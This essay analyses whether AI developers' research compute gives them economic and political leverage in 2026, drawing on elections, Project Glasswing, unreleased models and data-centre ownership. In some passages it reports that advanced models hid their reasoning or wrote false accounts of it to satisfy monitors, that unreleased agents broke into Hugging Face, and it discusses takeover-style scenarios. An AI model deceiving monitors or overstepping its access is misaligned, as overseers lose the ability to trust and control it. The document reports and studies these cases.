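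According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that many other companies might have models as capable as its Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic had a reason to stress how soon rivals would catch up, because it was explaining why organisations that run critical systems needed early access to its models. But it was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to emphasise its lead. The forecast covers "many" companies, so the first rival would presumably catch up sooner. It gives no separate figure for Chinese developers or for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

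A developer that follows the leader can reach the same level of ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Barnett uses, a rival that arrives six months later needs about 58% as much for the final training run, and one that arrives a year later needs a third. This assumes that the rival knows the newer methods, which is easier when the leader or someone else has published them.

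The lead also matters less for easy tasks. A company that uses AI to sort invoices may find that last year's model makes hardly any mistakes, so it has no reason to pay for this year's. It can move to a cheaper supplier well before that supplier catches up with the best models.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers for the tokens they use, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by the token can send their next request to another developer, though they may have to rewrite some instructions and repeat their tests.

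There is less evidence that customers switch. AI Tool Briefing reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in share of business spending in May 2026, according to an index from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards. This suggests that a better-known brand does not guarantee a lasting lead. But the shares could have crossed without any customer leaving OpenAI. For example, Anthropic would move ahead if its customers' spending rose from $50 to $250 while spending by OpenAI's customers rose from $100 to $200. Given retention of 900%, something like this may well have happened.

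A short lead can be profitable if customers stay after it ends. Suppose a developer spends an extra $2 billion on research and gains a six-month lead, which brings in an additional $600 million of revenue a month. Half of that revenue remains after the cost of serving the customers, so the developer earns $1.8 billion during the lead, $200 million less than it spent on the research. If half of the additional business stays for another year, the developer earns a further $1.8 billion and more than recovers its spending.

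Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes analyst Harrison Rolfes, who recommends much the same strategy. He thinks Anthropic needs to win business customers quickly and become so embedded in their work that switching would be costly. Agents could help, because a firm that has connected an agent to its files, software and approval procedures would have more to rebuild if it switched than a firm that only asks a model questions.

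A developer can also keep using the capital it raised while it had the best model after it loses the lead. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If a rival had released a better model the next day, Anthropic would still have had the cash and could have used it to finance research for its next model.

### When rivals' research cancels out

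Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 billion a year before research costs, and each can spend $10 billion or $20 billion on research. If they spend the same, they split the market equally. If one spends more, it gets $70 billion.

| Research spending | First developer keeps | Second developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend $10 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| First spends $20 billion, second $10 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion |
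| Both spend $20 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |

Each developer does better by spending $20 billion, whatever the other does. When both do so, each is $10 billion poorer than if both had spent less, and neither gains market share, though their customers get better models. The additional research only protects the position each company already had, but a company that stopped it alone would lose another $10 billion.

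Real markets differ from this example in two ways. Better models make the whole market larger, so both developers may earn more even if their shares don't change. And a third developer that can't afford $20 billion may drop out, leaving its customers to the other two. Rivals' research spending cancels out most when they have similar resources and learn quickly from one another, and when customers aren't going to buy much more.

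The AI market in 2026 was still growing fast, so the effects only partly cancelled out. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, which is consistent with stiffer competition. But the expensive short-term contracts explain at least part of the fall, and Dina reports that TechCrunch thought it was more likely a blip than a lasting problem.

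A developer's power over a customer depends more on its model's lead over competing models than on its revenue, because a customer is dependent, in Baldwin's sense, only to the extent that it would lose by leaving. Suppose a firm saves $10 million a year with the best model and $9 million with the second best. The leading developer can ask for concessions worth about $1 million before the firm leaves. If both models improve until they save $20 million and $19 million, the developers may sell twice as much, but the leader can still ask for only about $1 million in concessions.

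Research compute gives a developer this kind of leverage only while its rivals are behind or switching to them is expensive. Even then, some customers will resist. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still unresolved when the company filed to go public in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), although its revenue had grown enormously by then.

### Election spending in 2026

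AI companies' backers had more money for politics in 2026 than ever before, and they spent some of it on the November 3 midterm elections, mainly through super PACs. These American political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

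The AI industry is divided over regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

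Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. Such a condition restricts election spending less than it seems to, because a group can use the donation for other expenses and spend more of its remaining money on elections.

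The biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat therefore didn't give Leading the Future a nominee who shared its view of regulation.

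After that, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The table below lists the New York primary and seven general-election races, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future and linked groups | Public First | Result |
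|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (primary) | $8.1 million against Bores (D) | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in her primary | – | Buckhout lost |
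| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |

Each network got the result it wanted in two of its five races. The Republican lost six of the seven general-election races, regardless of which network supported or opposed them. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least seven Senate seats from Republicans and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats. With a swing that large, we can't tell from the results whether AI money gained or lost a candidate a few points.

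High success rates can be just as misleading. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors took as a model, reported that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Those donations may have earned some gratitude, but they are very unlikely to have decided who won.

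A lack of money didn't hold back the AI super PACs. Together they spent $79 million, while Anthropic spent about $108 million a day on compute in the third quarter. One of them, Leading the Future, ended the election with more than $20 million unspent. A developer with half of Anthropic's revenue, or a few rich investors with no developer, could have paid for the same campaigns. A better model that brings in another $10 billion therefore adds very little to what its developer can do in elections.

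### Access, attention and control

Political influence can mean getting a hearing, changing what politicians talk about, or getting the decision one wants. A donor or company may get a hearing without achieving the other two.

The leading developers have access to lawmakers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before Congress in 2026. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that lawmakers were becoming more willing to regulate AI development. They would probably want to hear from the head of a leading developer even if nobody connected with the company had donated anything. A leading model may be more useful for gaining access than the money it earns, because it gives officials a reason to ask for its developer's opinion, though they can still ignore that opinion.

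The networks also helped to put AI on the agenda. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending against and for him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But much of the attention hurt the donors. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked her opponent for having the AI industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, including one that attacked Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina for her support from an AI super PAC. Between 2020 and 2024, only two advertisements mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants candidates to believe that this message wins, but the number of races is large even if the group counted generously.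 Stan reports that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A candidate with AI money could be worse off for having it, like the mayoral candidate with nuclear weapons in Baldwin's example.

Control over legislation would be the most valuable to developers, but there is little sign that they have it. Leading the Future needs Congress to override state AI laws to achieve its main aim. On June 4, 2026, House members from both parties proposed overriding them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In exchange, the bill would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

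News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The Democrats then won control of both chambers, which probably makes a bill on Leading the Future's terms less likely.

A defender of the spending could reply that it deters legislators. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes an aim of punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may decide not to introduce an AI bill, and nobody would see that effect. Congress's failure to pass strict federal rules also suits a network that wants light regulation. This reply may be partly right, but Congress often fails to pass laws even without donors' influence. And a legislator who looked at the whole race would have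 seen that Public First spent even more to defend Bores. The two networks' money may therefore cancel out, much as rival developers' research does.

The clearest political effect of AI compute in 2026 was opposition to the data centres that house it. On election night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. They were presumably reacting to things like electricity bills and land use, and had no way of knowing which chips were used for research and which served customers. Compute did change how people voted, but the votes went against the developers, and a company that uses its success to get more chips will need more of the data centres that these voters rejected.

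## Does research compute matter politically before a model is released?

People outside an AI company respond to what they can use or see, as when customers pay for a model or voters reject a data centre. An unreleased model has no customers, and hardly anyone outside the company knows what it can do. A sceptic can therefore defend a narrower version of the inertness claim, that research compute has no political effect until the developer releases a model.

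Nobody seems to have published a full argument that research compute has no political effect before a model is released, but a sceptic could assemble one from three claims that various authors have defended. The first is that a capable system has no power until people let it act. The second is that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs rather than research. The third is that businesses adopt AI slowly, so even a released model changes little at first. These authors all expect AI to matter a great deal, and none of them concludes that research compute has no political effect before release. To reach that conclusion, the sceptic also has to assume that people don't react to a model until somebody puts it to use.

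### Capability and permission

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that a long chain of events separates a better model from its effects on society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that AI's benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys it, not when a company develops it. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

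Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* use radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists can still do something AI can't. Before a model can replace a radiologist, a hospital has to buy a product, its staff have to learn when to trust it, and regulators have to allow it.

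This argument is good for radiology but weaker for hacking, because someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital's permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models were responsible. A break-in isn't power in Baldwin's sense, since it doesn't get the victim to do anything in particular, but a credible threat of one could be.

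Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. People still supervised that work, so it falls well short of recursive self-improvement, but "nowhere close" now seems too strong.

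### Economic value and political weight

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the economic argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). American workers' output per hour grew by an average of about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research accounts for about the same amount, so research explains roughly a fifth of the growth. If AI had doubled research's contribution, output per hour would have grown by 2.3% a year.

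About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company that wants to profit from AI should mostly automate ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI which fully automated research, and did nothing else, would still add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they think its owner would have better uses for the AI.

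They may well be right about where the economic value lies, but that is a poor guide to political importance. Nuclear weapons add almost nothing to output per hour, yet governments have planned their foreign policy around them for 80 years.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that a company captures only a small part of the value of the research it pays for, because others benefit from the discoveries. This partly supports the sceptic, since a developer can't bargain with a discovery that everyone already has. But before publishing a discovery, the developer can decide who hears about it first.

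Their prediction about timing has held up less well. They expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research, because research requires much more than reasoning. They judged that just six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job required only abstract reasoning. But mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and in the autumn of 2026 unreleased models proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics while most American businesses still weren't using AI. AI hasn't taken over the whole of a mathematician's job, and the prediction may still be right for medicine.

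### Slow adoption outside, fast adoption inside

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

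Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a new ability, from diffusion, in which people change how they work to use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but she calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is therefore continuous with earlier technologies. The surveys can't settle that disagreement, because both sides expect a slow start.

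Surveys that count businesses using AI reveal little about how much particular businesses depend on it. They give a corner shop the same weight as a bank, although a developer might gain far more leverage from the bank. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year ago, so some businesses are becoming much more dependent on AI even though most don't use it.

Developers themselves adopt AI very quickly, which is a more serious problem for the sceptic. Anthropic estimated that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of its research and development work. If other organisations take ten years to make full use of a new model and its developer takes ten weeks, slow adoption increases the developer's advantage over them.

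### How many copies could a developer run?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that that advantage could become very large. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer with enough chips to train a model can afterwards use them to run an enormous number of copies.

Karnofsky imagined a model, arriving around 2036, that could do any intellectual work a person can do remotely. He assumed it would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. If training took a year, the developer could then use the same chips for a year to run about 317 million copies, equal in number to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

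No developer could do this in 2026. Running 10^30 operations would occupy all the world's AI chips for about four years, based on Epoch AI's count in May and the typical efficiency of recent hardware. Memory is another constraint, because the chips have to store the model and a record of what each agent is doing. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones.

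A developer with a tenth of that memory could run about 3 million to 17 million agents on leading models. The low end is about the size of Denmark's workforce, and the high end is slightly more than Australia's. Similarly, Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

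The cluster used for a single training run might support far fewer agents. If the world's stock of AI chips quadruples to 80 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, Epoch AI's range would come to about 0.4 to 2 agents per chip. A cluster of 50,000 chips could then run between 20,000 and 107,000 agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents active at once on its busiest internal platform, which is within this range.

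Karnofsky's figure is therefore about 20 to 100 times too high for a leading developer in the next year or so, though he was writing about 2036. The figure could quickly become more realistic. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because hardware has become cheaper.

He worried that AIs might turn against humanity, and he deliberately set aside why they would. The same arithmetic applies to agents that do exactly what their developer asks. In his account, such agents could earn money, do research, rent more servers and recruit human allies. For most of this, they need outsiders to buy or agree to something, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about external limits. But the developer wouldn't have to release the model. It could have a million agents write accounting software and sell the software to firms that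 never use the model. The chips running those agents would then be unavailable for experiments or customer traffic.

The leverage this gives the developer depends on what the agents do better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a secret model wouldn't help the developer much with political bets or lobbying. Otherwise, the developer could use it for both without anyone outside the company knowing it existed.

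### Apollo's argument about internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected developers to keep more of their best models for internal use. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so automating their work is an especially good use of a strong model. The developer with the best model then improves it fastest, which Stix and colleagues call a "winner takes all" dynamic. It may sell less access to its models so that competitors learn less about them. Eventually it could accumulate economic and political power without anyone noticing, which could gradually or abruptly disrupt democratic institutions.

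The start of this argument fits what happened in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model, Model 2, that Anthropic used heavily for coding, agents' work and generating data but had no plans to release. The company reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than between Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor Mythos. Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 isn't evidence of a change in strategy.

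There is less evidence that the winner takes all. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but OpenAI's had sped up by about the same factor earlier. If every leading developer gets a similar boost from its own models, much of the advantage cancels out.

Baldwin's definition also fits undetected power poorly, because it requires somebody to act differently. A company could secretly accumulate money, discoveries and capable agents, but these are only power resources until it uses them to influence someone. They can still be dangerous, because a company could collect them for a year and then use them in a day, when outsiders would have had no reason to prepare. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend that developers tell governments what their internal models can do.

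### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million of free usage, slightly less than it spent on compute on an average day in the third quarter.

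Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, the partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

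On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so most of the banks at the meeting probably couldn't use the model.

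This meeting is fairly good evidence against the claim that research compute has no political effect before a model is released. Two of the most senior economic officials in the United States apparently acted because of a model that was not on sale. Unnamed sources linked the meeting to Mythos, though Hassett confirmed that the officials had discussed cyber risks with the bankers. The meeting is also evidence against the assumption that people react to AI only after someone uses it on them.

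It is less clear whether Anthropic gained power from this. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after Amodei refused to remove safety restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei heads to the White House* (2026). Yet by mid-April the Treasury, American intelligence agencies and British financial regulators were seeking access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security. Amodei met the White House chief of staff on April 17. On April 29, Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain designation.

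Mythos clearly got government officials to listen to Anthropic, and it seems to have made parts of the government more willing to work with the company. But the draft was not a final decision, and the dispute with the Pentagon was still unresolved in June. The domain of Anthropic's influence was a group of agencies that wanted Mythos, and its scope was mainly whether they would do business with the company.

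Anthropic had clearer power over its partners. It initially made them keep their findings confidential, then let them publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. When it invited about 150 more organisations in June, it required each to meet its security standards before getting access. Some of the world's largest companies accepted limits on what they could publish to get a model they couldn't get elsewhere.

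Compute was also part of the dispute. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. Officials, including the AI adviser David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". If the Journal was right, officials' beliefs about Anthropic's compute affected who could use Mythos to protect their software. This compute was for running a model rather than for research, but Anthropic can move chips between the two.

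A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving a model to 50 organisations is a form of deployment, and that the benefits still depended on people. Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and fixing the flaws now takes longer than finding them, which is the kind of external limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An attacker doesn't face the same limit, because one unfixed flaw may be enough for an attack.

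For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. This lets it keep the flaws secret and later prove that it knew about them. Once it publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Until then, outsiders can't verify what the company says it knows.

The leverage from Mythos probably didn't last long. Anthropic expected many rivals to catch up within a year. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that, by late June, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If the evaluators tested only publicly available American models, Mythos may have kept its lead longer. In October Anthropic replaced the programme with three levels of access to its most capable models, open to any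 security professional who qualifies.

Narayanan argues that trying to stop powerful AI from spreading makes the eventual shock more sudden. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use the delay to prepare, but it could directly help only the organisations that Anthropic chose.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematics had a different kind of influence, because the company published the results without releasing the model. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September an unreleased model produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later, and these had a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a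 day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Developing it must have taken a great deal of research compute, but OpenAI could then try thousands of problems without designing a separate project for each.

A mathematician who had spent years on one of the solved problems presumably had to find something else to work on. OpenAI therefore influenced what some mathematicians do without giving them access to the model. But it couldn't use the proofs to demand anything from them, because anyone can use a published proof without permission. It could have kept more control by offering the proofs only to chosen universities, though it would have lost most of the publicity.

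The manuscripts had no obvious effect on legislation, but they may matter politically as evidence of what the unreleased model can do. An official has little reason to trust a company's description of a secret model, but independent experts can check a proof. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. The proofs don't show how good the model is at hacking or persuasion, but they make claims of a large advance in reasoning much harder to dismiss.

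Governments already make policy based on how far they expect research to get. In September, Bessent explained why the United States couldn't stop AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His fear that China would pull ahead doesn't depend on what either country's companies have released. His position benefits all American developers, though no single one can take credit for it.

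### Models that may never be released

In 2026, restrictions spread beyond Mythos. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) lists another restricted model, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, which is for biological research, an area that worries officials. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June, before GPT-5.6 launched, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its rollout. OpenAI's chief executive told employees that he didn't want this to become the long-term arrangement.

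By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies should ever release their best models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Researchers reported that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy monitors. Some staff wanted to keep future models internal, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

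The sources were anonymous, and worried staff may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But if the sources are right, they undermine an assumption of Narayanan and Kapoor's, that people could control AI even without giving it the right values. The pair thought this didn't seem particularly hard. Mills reports that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, though some insiders think the problem is fixable.

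A developer that can't control a model may also get less power from it, because the developer may not dare to use it. As an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company could still use a model it can't control for narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, such as proofs, while keeping it away from lobbying or finance.

Some of the people Mills describes want the best models to stay inside the companies, and customers to get access through products for particular kinds of work. A drug company might then receive a list of promising molecules but be unable to ask the model anything else. The developer would earn revenue and decide which industries got help, while outsiders would find it harder to judge what the model could do. They would also struggle to tell whether the company was holding the model back for safety, as Anthropic and OpenAI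 say they might, or for competitive advantage, as Stix and colleagues expected.

### What has to leave the company

Releasing a model is one of several ways research compute can affect outsiders. The table below lists what a developer has to share or send out for each kind of leverage.

| Kind of leverage | What leaves the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Income from renting out chips | Use of the chips | SpaceX's lease to Anthropic |
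| Faster research | Nothing | Anthropic's use of Model 2 |
| Threats to outside computers | A credible threat | None known |
| Officials' concern about a model | Believable information about its abilities | The Treasury's meeting with banks |
| Influence on other researchers' work | Results | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts |
| Conditions on partners | Access for a chosen few | Project Glasswing |
| Dependence among ordinary customers | A public model or product | Anthropic's growing sales to existing customers |
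| Hidden influence on many users' choices | A widely used model or product | None known |

Faster research gives a developer only potential power until it uses what it learned. Telling outsiders about an unreleased model can have an effect sooner, but the developer has to give up some secrecy. If Anthropic had told nobody about Mythos, Bessent would presumably have had no reason to call the banks, and no agency would have asked for access. A government that learned about the model might also try to restrict it or take control of it.

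To influence the public broadly, a developer still needs a product that many people use. If the developer in the earlier example had kept its biased model internal, the model would not have influenced any firm's choice of accounting software. Developers that restrict their best models therefore lose some influence over millions of users, who can switch to a rival's public model, but gain more influence over a few hundred organisations that have no alternative.

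## Can governments and suppliers take the compute away?

A developer that restricts access to a model can set terms for its partners only while it has chips to run the model on. Most of those chips belong to someone else and are in buildings that are easy to find. The owner of a building can lock the developer out, and a government can order the owner to do so. A sceptic can therefore accept that research compute gives a developer leverage and still doubt that the developer has much power.

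Whether a government can take compute away depends only partly on the law. Legal authority to close a cluster matters little if the government needs a year to use it or doesn't want to. Closing the cluster also doesn't take away the models and discoveries already produced on it.

### Who owns the chips

Cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mostly on Amazon and Google in 2025, then added SpaceX and CoreWeave. The AI laboratories inside Google, Meta and SpaceX get their chips through their parent companies, which own most of those chips and can reassign them to advertising systems or cloud customers. Meta also signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025, so those suppliers could cut off part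 of its compute.

Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI, which rents its chips, used 10% to 15%. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, because about half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business.

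Some of the rented capacity is very concentrated. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic was probably its only major user. The campus supplied roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's compute, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If Amazon had closed the campus and Anthropic had spread the loss evenly, Greenblatt's formula suggests that research would have slowed by about 20%, or closer to 30% if Anthropic had taken the whole loss from research. That would have been a serious loss, but Anthropic would still have been one of the best-equipped developers in the world.

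Anthropic also depends on a direct competitor, SpaceX, for compute. SpaceX can end its original lease with Anthropic at three months' notice. That lease cost Anthropic $3.75 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a third of its compute bill. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual price, so SpaceX's share of Anthropic's chips is probably smaller than its share of the bill.

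### Long contracts and borrowed money

Most of Anthropic's other agreements are harder to get out of. Forlini reports that the company has committed $417 billion to capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, under contracts of one to 20 years, and another $125 billion to $150 billion to capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Kahn reports that at least $389.9 billion of its commitments are to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft.

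These contracts also bind the suppliers, and a supplier that cut Anthropic off without cause would presumably owe large damages. But Anthropic's prospectus warns that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, pay to use its models and compete with it.

Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct to depend less on its suppliers. Partners will find the land, buildings and electricity and manage the sites, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Forlini describes this as essentially setting up its own data centres, though Anthropic will be renting them. The programme gives Anthropic more control over the chips but makes it depend on its new landlords. Power is scarce enough that companies reserve it far ahead. In *Anthropic, Adding It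 Up*, capefearadvisors notes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus belonging to the data-centre company TeraWulf, which will deliver the capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Lenders also have a claim on some of the chips. In a typical arrangement, financiers create a company that borrows money, buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. According to capefearadvisors, one such company has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Forkast counts $71 billion of such debt, apparently including a second deal of about $36 billion that was still preliminary. If Anthropic stopped paying, the owner of the chips could use Broadcom's guarantee and look for another company to lease them.

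### Four reasons compute is easy to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas compute is detectable (large clusters need big buildings and a lot of electricity), excludable (a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical chip), quantifiable (an inspector can count chips and look up their speed) and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

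A data center campus that draws over 600 megawatts, like Amazon's in Indiana, is very hard to hide. But an outside observer can't tell whether the chips are being used to serve customers or train a successor model, and a developer can switch between the two without moving any hardware.

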